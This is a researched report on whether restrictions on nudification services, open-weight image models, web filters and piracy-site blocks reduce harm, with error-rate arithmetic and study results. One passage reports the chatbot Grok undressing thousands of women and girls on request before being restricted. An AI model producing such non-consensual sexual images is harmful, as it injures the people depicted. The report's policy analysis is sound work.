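# Whether access restrictions on nudification and open-weight image tools can work

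## What the tools are, where access can be cut, and how a restriction is scored

Nudification is the use of AI to remove or alter the clothing of a real person in an image, or to place that person in a sexual image. It produces one form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which is any intimate image of an identifiable person, real or AI-generated, made or shared without that person's consent. Most of the people in these images are women and girls. Faked nudes are older than computers, but they used to take time and some skill. Today a user can upload an ordinary photograph and get one within minutes.

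The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, counted 181 nudification websites in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Together they drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Governments and companies have tried to cut off access. Britain and the US state of Minnesota have outlawed supplying the tools, Apple and Google have removed apps from their stores, and some websites must now check their visitors' ages. Whether such measures can work depends on how the tools reach people and on what counts as working.

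### Models, add-ons, tools and services

Every AI image generator runs on a model, a file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer sets by training on huge collections of pictures. Some developers keep that file on their own computers, so users can reach the model only through an app, a website or a programming interface (a channel for requests from other software), and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, is perhaps the best-known open-weight image model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts downloads of Stable Diffusion's two most popular versions on one website at 5 million a month. People also use image models for advertising, animation and teaching, so a rule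 against the models themselves would restrict that work too.

A tool is software that the user runs, while a service is software that someone else runs and the user reaches through an app, website or programming interface. A service has an operator that can be fined, cut off from payments or have its site taken down, but a tool on a home computer has no such operator. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that developers of open-weight models can't track them after download. (The abbreviations stand for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.) A developer can ask for contact details and make users accept a policy before downloading, which records who took the model but can't control what they do with it.

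A general image model contains no information about what a particular private person looks like. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can supply it. This small add-on file adapts an image model to a particular person, style or subject without changing the large model itself. People share LoRAs on model hubs, websites where developers publish models and add-ons for others to download. Many LoRAs are harmless, but many others are harmful, or at least appear to be. On one hub, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total by the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRAs. Uploaders used the tag loosely, since at least one of these celebrities had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

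Mai and colleagues point out that someone can combine a general picture-editing model with a LoRA of one woman to do what neither file does alone. A hub that inspects uploads one at a time may therefore find nothing to remove.

### The path of one image

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, which play five roles. Training data, models and user interfaces create the images, and distribution channels spread them. Online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find tools for making them. Developer platforms, including model hubs, and service providers, such as web hosts, keep the rest running, and payment firms collect the money. The paper criticizes existing policy because each measure targets one category and leaves the others operating.

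A developer first trains a base model on pictures scraped from the web, including pornography, and the model learns what naked bodies look like. Someone else adapts it, perhaps with an add-on from a model hub. An operator then puts the adapted model on rented servers and builds a website or phone app around it. The trade is more concentrated at this stage because many sites share suppliers and operators. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites in its sample used the same company, Cloudflare, to deliver their pages and absorb attacks. It saw no sign that the suppliers knew what their customers were selling. Among 28 sites it examined closely, it also found at least a dozen clusters in which one operator appeared to run several addresses.

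The operator needs visitors. The ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months. Just over half came directly, from people who typed the address or had saved it. A quarter came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7%, or more than 4 million visits, from display advertisements. Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. The direct visits are harder to interpret because those people first found the address somewhere, and it may well have been in a search result or an advertisement.

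Most sites let users upload a photograph and make a few images for free, then sell credits for more, sometimes for as little as a dollar an image. An article from USENIX, an association of computing researchers, describes the whole process as taking a few clicks and a credit card. Some checkouts that look like ordinary card payments settle in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the merchant.

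Each link in this chain has a gatekeeper, and each gatekeeper leaves something open.

| Restriction | Where it acts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub deletes a model or LoRA | Before anyone downloads the file | Copies already on people's computers |
| Web host drops a site | Between the site and the public | A move to another host |
| App store removes an app | On phones | The same service on the web |
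| Search engine or advertising platform hides a site | Where new users find it | Visitors who know the address |
| Payment firm refuses the seller | At the operator's income | Free images and other ways to pay |
| Internet provider blocks a site | Among that provider's subscribers | New addresses, and users who appear to be elsewhere |
| Age check | At the site's front door | Every adult |

Unlike the other restrictions, the age check targets only minors, so it can keep a fifteen-year-old from nudifying a classmate but does not stop an adult from doing the same to a colleague.

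The same model can also be available through several routes. In January 2026, after users of the social network X had prompted the chatbot Grok to undress thousands of women and girls, X limited the chatbot's image replies to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues note that journalists could still use the same model for free through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X. Most of the table does not apply to a person who runs an open-weight model at home, because there is no shop, no seller to cut off and no point of entry at which to check anyone's age. Only the hub's rule directly affects this route, and only until the person has downloaded the model.

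### Two ways to be wrong

A restriction can over-block, by restricting what should be allowed, or under-block, by allowing what should be restricted. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app store holds 1,000 picture-editing apps, 50 of them abusive, and that its filter misjudges 6% of the abusive apps and 6% of the lawful ones.

| | Filter removes it | Filter leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
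| Abusive app | 47 (correct) | 3 (under-blocking) | 50 |
| Lawful app | 57 (over-blocking) | 893 (correct) | 950 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

The filter classifies about 940 of 1,000 apps correctly, but 57 of the 104 apps it removes are lawful. An error rate means very little unless its total is stated, because those 57 apps are 6% of all lawful apps and 55% of removed apps. A store defending its filter will quote the first figure, and a developer whose app was wrongly removed will quote the second. The total matters for under-blocking too, since the three missed apps are 6% of the abusive apps and about 0.3% of the apps still on sale.

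The lopsided result comes from the base rate, the share of abusive apps in the whole collection. Write b for that share, f for the fraction of lawful apps that the filter wrongly removes and m for the fraction of abusive apps that it misses. Then

lawful share of removals = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

With b at 5% and both error rates at 6%, this gives the 55% above. If the same 50 abusive apps were in a store of 10,000 and the error rates didn't change, the filter would remove 597 lawful apps and 47 abusive ones, so 93% of its removals would be mistakes. If half the apps in the store were abusive, the same error rates would make 6% of removals mistakes.

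Real collections differ by about this much. Hawkins and colleagues labelled Stable Diffusion variants by hand on two hubs and found that 11 of 3,872 on one and 799 of 7,119 on the other depict an identifiable person. On the first hub, the invented filter would delete about 232 other models to catch 10 of the 11. On the second, it would delete about 379 to catch 751, so the same rule could be defensible there even if it looks reckless on the first.

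It is also hard to decide which app-store apps belong in the top row of the table. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched the Apple and Google stores for apps that put one person's face on another's body. They found 420, of which 155 worked on their devices and let the user supply both pictures. They tested those 155 with AI-generated faces and nude bodies. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, 109 produced the fake nude and another 16 blocked some attempts but not all. The 109 are 70% of the apps tested and 26% of those found. The share among all picture apps is unknown.

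None of these apps described itself as a nudifier, and many were promoted as a way to have a laugh with friends. A store that removes only self-declared nudifiers would therefore have missed all 109. Banning every face-swap app would have removed all 109, but also the 30 that refused every nude picture. Judging either rule also depends on whether an unfiltered joke app counts as abusive. The test showed what the apps allow, but not how many customers use them that way.

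### What users do next

Even a well-targeted restriction may not stop people who want to use these tools. Noncompliance means that the provider ignores the restriction, so its users notice no change. Circumvention means that a user still reaches the restricted provider, for example through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the user appear to be in another place. Substitution means that a user moves from a restricted provider to an unrestricted one. Cessation means that a user stops altogether because of the restriction.

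Traffic figures can be misleading about how much a restriction reduces use. Suppose a site begins to check ages and its British visits fall by half. Some of the missing visitors are using VPNs and are now counted as Dutch or American, and others have moved to a site without a check. Only those who have stopped count towards the net reduction in use. If a site doesn't comply, its traffic doesn't fall at all, and this is a serious possibility for nudification sites. Of the 163 that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain in April 2026, two checked ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did neither.

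Besides switching to another service, a user who loses a website can in principle run an open-weight model at home. That takes patience and a decent computer, which probably deters many people who now pay a dollar for a picture. The share deterred needs to be measured, and it could differ a good deal between curious teenagers and committed abusers.

### What "work" could mean

Someone who says a restriction works might mean that it leads to fewer tools, users, images or victims. Most studies measure only the first two, because websites and visitors are visible from outside. Even those counts can mislead. If one operator runs ten addresses, it may keep all its customers after nine are closed. The 40 million monthly visitors probably include people counted at several sites and people who left without using a tool.

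Images are much harder to count than model downloads. Hawkins and colleagues could count downloads, but one download can yield any number of images, and the hubs have no record of them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, came closer by counting posts on forums where people share and request such material. One of the largest sites for it closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against publishing these images. By the first measure, the closure was a success because it removed a notorious site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro then looked at three other forums. For each, they combined the forum's ordinary pornographic sections into a comparison, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the spring of 2025, and measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

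On one forum, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted. On a board where people post requests, the excess was about 3,300 a week, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts there asked for fake sexual images. No section showed a statistically significant fall. The rise on the first forum began in March, before either event, so the closure cannot explain all of it. Still, these numbers show little sign of suppression, though they count only public posts and don't measure the pictures people make and keep to themselves.

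Grok, by contrast, appeared to have stopped fulfilling requests to alter women's pictures after the January restrictions, although users still made such requests in more than 33,000 posts in February 2026 and 15,000 in March. A count of users or requests would have missed this improvement on that one service.

Restrictions are meant to protect victims, but victims are the hardest to count. Daffalla and colleagues cite a press tally of publicly reported cases since 2023 that covers about 90 schools and more than 600 students. The true total is higher, because many victims never learn of the images and others do not report them. The number of victims also can't be inferred from the number of images, since ten fakes of ten classmates have more victims than a thousand fakes of one actress. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied nudification on a large anonymous message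 board. According to Mai and colleagues, it found that people who are not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets there, against 4.7% in earlier studies. A restriction could halve the number of images by blocking celebrity material and barely reduce the number of victims.

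## Web filters in libraries, schools and homes

A web filter is software that checks the pages a user requests and blocks some of them. It can run on one computer, on a school or library network, or at an internet provider. Most filters use a list of addresses that the maker has sorted into categories such as pornography or gambling, and some also look for particular words. A filter works without the site's cooperation, so it can block sites whose operators ignore fines and age-check rules.

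Researchers have measured web filters' errors since 2000, mostly for filters aimed at pornography. Pornography is easier to recognise than an innocent-looking face-swap app, so these results may overstate how accurately filters would identify nudification tools. The oldest results may instead understate it, because filters were much cruder then.

### The first tests

Bennett Haselton ran Peacefire, an American website critical of web filters, and admitted that he was biased against them. To avoid accusations of choosing bad examples, he took the first 1,000 working .com domains in alphabetical order in June 2000. In *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, Haselton (2000) tested popular filters on these domains and checked the sites they blocked as pornography. SurfWatch blocked 51 sites, of which 42 were not pornographic. Cyber Patrol wrongly blocked 17 of 21, SafeServer 10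 of 29, Bess 7 of 26 and AOL's parental controls 1 of 5. Many of Cyber Patrol's mistakes were sites selling things like tools and home repair kits.

These error rates, from 20% to 82%, are shares of the blocked sites. Cyber Patrol's errors were 1.7% of all 1,000 sites, and Bess's were 0.7%.

The test was small. Five blocked sites are too few to judge AOL by, and Haselton warned readers not to trust the second digit of the other rates. He also didn't measure how much pornography the products missed. He reported in *A Critique of Filtering* (2002) that a repeat with 1,000 randomly chosen domains gave similar results.

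Cyber Patrol's Susan Getgood blamed the errors on a bug that blocked harmless sites when they shared a server address with a pornographic one, and said that the company had fixed it in the versions for schools and libraries. N2H2, which made Bess, apparently corrected only the errors in the sample. After Haselton published his SurfWatch results, he found that Bess still made errors further down the list but no longer made them in the first 1,000 domains, so he had to test it on the second 1,000.

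Haselton had measured only one of the two errors. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) measured both in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a study funded by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity. They imitated a teenager searching for 24 health topics and six pornographic ones, and sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tested seven products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three settings each.

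| Setting | Pornographic sites missed (share of 516) | Health sites blocked (share of 2,467) |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 13% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 9% | 24% |

The strictest settings blocked about 20 more of the pornographic sites than the loosest, and about 560 more of the health sites. The products differed little from one another at the loosest setting, so a school's choice of setting mattered more than its choice of product. The strictest settings also covered subjects such as violence and gambling, and having to recognise more subjects probably caused some of the extra mistakes.

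The filters did worse on some subjects than their averages suggest. According to Government Technology's *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, the moderate setting blocked 27% of the sites about condoms and 20% of those about safe sex. The strictest setting blocked half of the sexual health sites. Some filters at that setting blocked a US government page on genital herpes and a federal guide to birth control.

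N2H2 called the results a "major victory" for filtering, according to the news report *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*. The claim had some support, since at the loosest setting the filters caught 87% of the pornography and blocked very little health information. Victoria Rideout, a Kaiser vice president and one of the researchers, agreed that "a little filtering is probably OK". But only one of the 20 school districts and library systems the researchers surveyed was using the loosest setting.

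In 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the Online Policy Group studied how web filters affected schoolwork. They searched the web for phrases from the official curriculums of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, then ran nearly a million of the resulting pages through two rival filters, Bess and SurfControl. On the settings schools were most likely to use, the filters blocked between 0.36% and 3.24% of the pages.

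The researchers then inspected samples of the blocked pages. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, a federal law, requires schools that take certain funds to block obscene images, child pornography and images harmful to minors. By EFF's count, 291 of 294 pages that Bess blocked and 315 of 324 that SurfControl blocked fell outside that requirement.

The headline error rate of 97% to 99% includes many pages in categories that the software blocked on purpose, such as online shops and sites on free hosting services. The law did not require blocking these pages, but the filter was working as designed. A better measure of the software is the share of blocked pages it put in the wrong category, which was between a third and a half. Bess had classed a page on Colorado's theatre curriculum as pornography, and SurfControl had classed a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit.

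Searches for school topics also turn up hardly any pornography, which raises the headline rate further. The researchers searched the unblocked pages for sexual words and found nine pages that the law would probably have covered, but this method is too rough to estimate the share of pornography the filters missed.

### Missing less by blocking more

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, had much better samples because the US government could subpoena them. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 would have made commercial pornography sites check visitors' ages. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged it, and the Department of Justice had to show that less restrictive measures, such as filtering, would not achieve the same goal.

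The government hired Stark to measure how well filters worked. Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* describes random samples of 50,000 pages from Google's index in 2006 and about a million from Microsoft's MSN index in 2005, and a week of searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo. A team at the consultancy CRA International sorted more than 63,000 working pages by eye and tested 15 combinations of filter product and setting.

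Pornography made up 1.1% of the pages in Google's index. The table gives seven of the 15 results for that index, and its last column applies the previous section's base-rate arithmetic to Stark's figures.

| Filter and setting | Missed (share of adult pages) | Blocked (share of clean pages) | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 |
| CyberSitter Default | 12.7% | 3.6% | 3.7 |
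| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
| MSN Teen | 17.7% | 21.9% | 24 |
| CyberPatrol Custom | 31.0% | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| Net Nanny Level 2 | 44.0% | 3.3% | 5.3 |
| Norton Custom | 58.4% | 0.9% | 1.9 |

Filters that caught more pornography generally blocked more harmless pages too. AOL's was the only one of the 15 combinations that missed fewer than 10% of pornographic pages, but it blocked more than a fifth of harmless ones. Norton's blocked almost no harmless pages but missed most of the pornography. Every combination that blocked fewer than 2% of harmless pages missed at least 28% of pornographic ones.

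But some filters are simply worse than others. SafeEyes blocked fewer clean pages and missed less pornography than MSN Teen. Net Nanny blocked as many clean pages as SafeEyes but missed nearly three times as much pornography. Reducing one error means increasing the other only once a filter is about as good as its technology allows.

Google's sample contained only about 110 adult pages, so AOL's 8.9% miss rate represents roughly ten pages. Stark put the lower confidence limit for that rate at 5.6%.

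He also tested the filters on pages that people find through searches. Adult pages were 1.7% of results in the week of ordinary searches and 14.1% of results for 685 very popular queries. AOL's filter blocked about 22 clean pages for each adult page in the search indexes, 7.6 in the ordinary search results and 1.1 in the popular ones. It blocked between 12% and 24% of clean pages in all three samples, so the ratio fell mostly because there was more pornography to catch.

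Both sides could cite these numbers. During the trial, the Sun Journal reported that an ACLU lawyer had told reporters filters were "more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark". This was true of AOL's filter in the search indexes, but that filter also blocked nearly a quarter of the clean pages there.

Stark criticised the studies that the ACLU's expert cited. One had collected its test pages by searching Google for "free adult sex", and filters do well on pages like that. Haselton had made a similar complaint about magazine reviewers, who picked test sites from the same web directories that filter makers used to build their lists.

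A weakness in the government's case was that only 44% of the adult pages in Google's index were American. A filter can block foreign pages as easily as domestic ones, but an age-check law has to be enforceable against foreign publishers. Stark estimated, however, that about 90% of the nominally free foreign pages had commercial ties to the United States.

### Britain's broadband and mobile filters

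Britain tried filtering on a much larger scale. In 2013 the government persuaded the four biggest broadband companies, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, to offer every household a filter. Mobile networks had already begun switching filters on by default, and they usually require customers to prove that they are over 18 before turning them off. No law required any of this. (Providers also block piracy sites under court orders, whatever the customer prefers.)

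Rowe and King (2015) were the first to measure these filters' accuracy, in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*. They used data from the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights charity that King worked for. The group had rented an internet line from each major provider, switched on the filter at its default setting and requested large numbers of websites, starting with the 100,000 most popular. By March 2015 it had about 6.3 million results. Rowe and King compared what each filter blocked with what its provider said it would block, using the categories of a volunteer-run web directory.

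| Provider | Missed (share of pages its policy covers) | Wrongly blocked (share of pages its policy allows) | Wrong (share of all pages it blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 38% | 0.6% | 58% |
| Sky | 76% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TalkTalk | 82% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Virgin Media | 49% | 0.2% | 89% |
| EE | 36% | 0.2% | 72% |
| O2 | 30% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Three | 37% | 0.4% | 82% |
| Vodafone | 43% | 0.3% | 92% |

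The paper's abstract gives over-blocking rates of 2% to 6%, but its results table lists 0.002 to 0.006, or 0.2% to 0.6%. The decimal point in the abstract seems to be misplaced. Even at the lower rates, most of the pages each filter blocked were ones its own policy allowed, because forbidden pages are rare.

TalkTalk's 82% miss rate covers every subject its filter was meant to block, including gambling and games, so it doesn't mean that 82% of pornography got through. TalkTalk had the longest list of forbidden subjects and so had more to miss. The volunteers' directory also left out 15% of the pages and filed some wineries under headings that had nothing to do with alcohol. Rowe and King think the true accuracy could be lower than they measured, since sites in the directory are probably better known. The broadband filters' scores did fall over time, probably because people began to submit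 smaller and more obscure sites.

In 2019 the Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* described wrongly blocked sites and what happened when people complained. The group had tested 35 million sites and found about 760,000 that at least one filter blocked. They included churches, a watchmaker, a charity for homeless people and at least 59 sites for victims of domestic or sexual abuse, 14 of which were still blocked. A test of about 9,000 Scottish charities found around 50 blocked, including a service for young women who had survived rape.

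The Open Rights Group campaigns against these filters, and many of its examples came from people looking for mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The providers told the group that they misclassified 0.01% of sites. For BT, that would be about 2,300 sites, or less than 1% of the 284,242 it blocked, whereas Rowe and King's figure was 58%. Some of the gap may come from pages that the directory and BT categorised differently, but the providers published no data to support their number. The group's keyword search found more than 1,700 blocked sites that appeared to belong to wedding businesses, though nobody checked them individually.

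In 2015, an official working group on over-blocking reported that no website owner had complained through Internet Matters, the body that the broadband companies fund to handle such cases. By 2019, however, the Open Rights Group's own tool had led to more than 1,300 successful complaints. The Open Rights Group argues that owners rarely suspect a block, because nothing tells them about it and their own connection may work normally. Richardson saw the same problem in 2002 and suggested that filter companies set up one website where anyone could check for blocks (Woznicki, 2002, *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*). N2H2 replied that it already offered a checker for its own product.

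Complaining worked fairly well for people who managed to do it. Providers took eight days on average to reply in 2018, though Vodafone took 21. But of 1,072 requests that year, 294 had received no answer and led to no change by March 2019, and 153 of those were about sites that the provider's own policy allowed. Mobile customers could appeal to the British Board of Film Classification, which sets the networks' common standard. Broadband companies offered no appeal, and BT told complainants in an automatic reply that an outside supplier made the decisions.

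Mobile networks' filters also gave different results under a common standard. Of the sites that at least one of four networks blocked, 58% were open on at least one of the others. For each of those sites, at least one network must have been wrong, either to block it or to leave it open.

### Whether children saw less

A filter that blocks nine in ten pornographic pages can still change little, because a child may have an unfiltered phone or a friend with one. Many homes had no filter. Six months after the broadband filters appeared, 5% of new customers at BT, 8% at Sky, 4% at Virgin Media and 36% at TalkTalk had taken one up. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions* cites research in Australia, Britain and the United States in which very few parents had used filters, largely because they expected their children to get round them.

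In a 2017 study of bad experiences online among British adolescents, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute compared those in homes with and without filters. They had expected filters to help but found convincing evidence that the filters did not, according to *Family and Educational Strategies for Cyberbullying Prevention*, a review of the field. They also worried that over-blocking could keep teenagers, particularly gay and transgender teenagers, from information about sex, health and identity, Medical Xpress reported in 2017.

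Their next study, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018), looked at pornography directly. They first analysed an existing survey of 13,176 people in the European Union, then ran a study of 1,004 people in Britain. They had committed to the analysis of the British study in advance, which makes a chance result less likely. In both, caregivers reported whether they used a filter and adolescents reported what they had seen.

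The Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography* reports that whether a home had a filter explained less than half a percent of the differences in adolescents' exposure to sexual material. The European data suggested that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one adolescent from seeing such material, which equals one to six fewer exposed adolescents per 100 households. A reduction of six per 100 would be worth having, but the British study found no significant protection.

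Both studies were observational. Some parents install a filter because their child has already seen something it is meant to block, which would hide a real benefit. Others filter and also supervise closely, which would make filters look better than they are. Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials for this reason. Still, if home filters worked anything like as well for children as they do on test pages, a comparison of this size would probably have shown it.

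School filters cover only part of a pupil's day, and sometimes only some of the devices in the school. In a sample of mostly Black and Hispanic American adolescents, 10% said they had watched pornography in a public high school, according to *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence*. Their state required schools to filter, but some state filtering laws cover only the school's computers and not pupils' phones.

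Turner (2021), in *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems*, examined the complete logs of one filter at a high school in Western Australia, covering about 72 million student requests from the last months of 2010 and 2011. About one request in ten was for something on the school's blocklist of 1,393 entries. The filter let through 56% of these requests in 2010 and 39% in 2011. In 2010, 1,589 of 1,672 students (95%) got past the filter, as did 1,523 of 1,771 (86%) in 2011.

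This sounds like a school full of hackers, and I doubt it was.

The filter failed to control one route across the school's own network, and all the forbidden pages that got through took that route. In 2010, 96% of all student traffic used it, mostly for permitted pages, so many students may not have known they were bypassing the filter. The forbidden sites they requested most were Facebook, YouTube, a news site that browsers opened by default, and advertising networks that load automatically inside other pages. None of the ten most requested was a pornography site.

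Between the two periods, a new employee broke the filter by changing its settings, and it stayed broken until Turner noticed on a visit to collect data. Turner says one school can't stand for others, but this filter failed because of how people configured and maintained it, and a more accurate blocklist would not have helped.

### What better classifiers would fix

Some early filtering mistakes came from the limits of the technology at the time. Cyber Patrol blocked the web page of Haselton's friend Frank because the filter's list of dirty word fragments included "ank", apparently from "spanking". Haselton also tested a filter that was supposed to recognise pornographic pictures by counting skin-coloured pixels. It gave the same score to 50 pornographic images and 50 photographs of faces. A modern image classifier can tell a face from a naked body, and a modern language model can tell a support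 group for rape survivors from a pornography site.

Britain's filters were still making the older kind of mistake in 2019. They had blocked more than 100 sites about drains, possibly because plumbers and services that get round filters both offer "unblocking". Most of those blocks had gone by the time the Open Rights Group published its findings, so the filters' makers could fix such mistakes when they noticed them.

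Better classification would greatly reduce the mistaken blocks that result from adult pages being rare, but it wouldn't eliminate them. In Google's index, SafeEyes blocked 3.5 clean pages for every adult page it blocked, so 78% of its blocks were mistakes. If a new classifier wrongly blocked clean pages and missed adult pages at a tenth of SafeEyes's rates, about 23% of its blocks would still be mistakes.

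Other errors come from the categories people choose to block. A filter set to block "alcohol" will block pubs and breweries even if it classifies every page correctly, and most of EFF's 97% to 99% came from choosing categories beyond what the law required. Human reviewers also disagree. BT and TalkTalk agreed to unblock one pub's website but refused to unblock another's, less than 30 miles away. One provider insisted that a dating app for couples with "alternative sexual preferences" was pornography, although it contained none.

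Block lists also go out of date. When a domain changes hands, the new owner can inherit a block prompted by the previous owner's content. Filter makers have little reason to keep rechecking sites, since a parent is more likely to complain about pornography that gets through than about a harmless site that is blocked. N2H2's cleaned-up sample suggests that tests can mislead too, because a company that knows which sites an examiner will use can correct those and leave the rest.

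Most websites now encrypt their pages, so an internet provider can see which site a customer visits but not which page, and must block the whole site or none of it. In 2019 only BT's strictest setting blocked Twitter or Reddit. A household's broadband filter could have stopped Grok's images on X, formerly Twitter, only by blocking the whole site. Software on the child's device can check the page itself, but a parent has to install it on every device the child uses.

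## Blocking pirate websites: one site against many

Court-ordered blocks on pirate websites are easier to study than household filters. The blocks began on known dates and covered almost every subscriber, so economists could compare what people did before and after.

Section 97A of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers block a website, according to ISPreview, a broadband news site. The first order, in October 2011, made providers block Newzbin2, an index of pirated files. By April 2015 the courts had ordered blocks on more than 125 sites.

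### Names and addresses

A website has a domain name and at least one IP address, the number of a server that delivers its pages. When someone types the name, a directory called the domain name system supplies the address. An internet provider can block a name by making its own directory return no answer, which normally makes only that site unreachable. It can also discard all traffic to the server's address, which makes every site on that server unreachable.

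Neither method removes anything from the internet. Users can switch to another pirate site, or get around the block with a VPN or a copy of the site under a new name.

### Three rounds in Britain

In May 2012 Britain's largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, began blocking The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular pirate site. They blocked 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three rounds with records from a company that pays people to let it monitor their web use. Their research programme receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, which has an interest in the results.

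The blocks applied to nearly everyone, so there was no unaffected comparison group. Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all. A block does nothing to someone who never visited the site, so any effect should grow with earlier use. They tracked users for three months before and three months after each round of blocks. They had individual records on 24,620 people for 2014, but the company released only totals for ten groups of users for 2012 and 2013, so the results for those years are weaker.

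In simplified form, their model for 2014 was

ln(expected visits) = u + aP + bPT

"Visits" means one person's monthly visits to one kind of site, and u is that person's usual level. P is 0 before the block and 1 after it, and T is how many times a month the person used to visit the blocked sites. The term a covers changes that affected everyone, such as the growing popularity of Netflix, and b is the extra change for each monthly visit the person used to make to the blocked sites. For paid streaming services b was 0.0104, so someone who used to visit the blocked sites ten times a month used paid services about 11% more than they otherwise would have.

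| Round | Sites blocked | Visits to those sites | Other pirate sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming, among users of the blocked sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 | Fell 80–95% | Torrent sites rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell 80–90% | Cyberlockers fell, torrent sites did not | Rose | Rose 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell 88% | Fell, by an uncertain amount | No clear change | Rose 7–12% |

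(Torrent sites index files that users copy from one another, and cyberlockers store the files themselves.)

The single block moved people to other pirate sites, but it may also have reduced piracy overall. The heaviest users had visited The Pirate Bay 231 times a month. After the block they visited it about 12 times a month, and their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the visits lost. But a visit is a browsing session, and a user can get any number of films in one session, so these people may have pirated nearly as much as before.

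In 2014, the 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month also cut their monthly visits to unblocked pirate sites from 179 to 62. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since people picked out for unusually heavy use in one quarter tend to use less in the next. Their visits to unblocked sites were also falling slightly before November, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the effect. An earlier version, *Website Blocking Revisited*, put the fall in total piracy at 22% among affected users.

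These results don't show how many people gave up piracy altogether. The heaviest users still averaged about 78 visits a month to pirate sites, counting both blocked and unblocked ones. Lawful services did gain, but the 7% to 12% increase amounted to only one extra visit per person every four to six months.

Blocking many sites may do more than blocking one because it makes a replacement harder to find. Someone who loses only The Pirate Bay probably knows another site, but someone who loses 19 sites at once may have to find a new one, learn to use it and risk malware. Danaher and colleagues also considered whether a mass block scares people by showing that the authorities are serious. Fear should reduce every kind of piracy, but in 2013 visits fell at cyberlockers and not at torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites were link sites, which help people find files on cyberlockers, so the researchers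 think the blocks worked by making files harder to find.

The rounds differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix had reached Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay that May had fewer lawful services to turn to than people in later rounds. Each later round also added to blocks already in place. With only three rounds in one country, nobody can fully separate the effect of the number of sites from the effect of the date.

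### Whether the effect lasts

Blocking The Pirate Bay failed in the Netherlands too. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026), a review from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites a Dutch study by Poort and colleagues. About 27% of consumers had downloaded from illegal sources in the past year, and 70% to 72% of them did not respond to the block. The block did not lastingly reduce the number of illegal downloaders, because people learned to get round it and others started downloading. Poort and colleagues added that the effects of legal action against file sharing often fade after about six months.

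Closing a site doesn't necessarily work better than blocking it. Danaher and colleagues cite research on Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films stored elsewhere. Its closure removed the links but left the films online. Lawful viewing didn't rise, other pirate sites gained visitors and new link sites appeared. But when the US authorities shut Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, those files went offline and digital film revenues rose by 6.5% to 8.5%.

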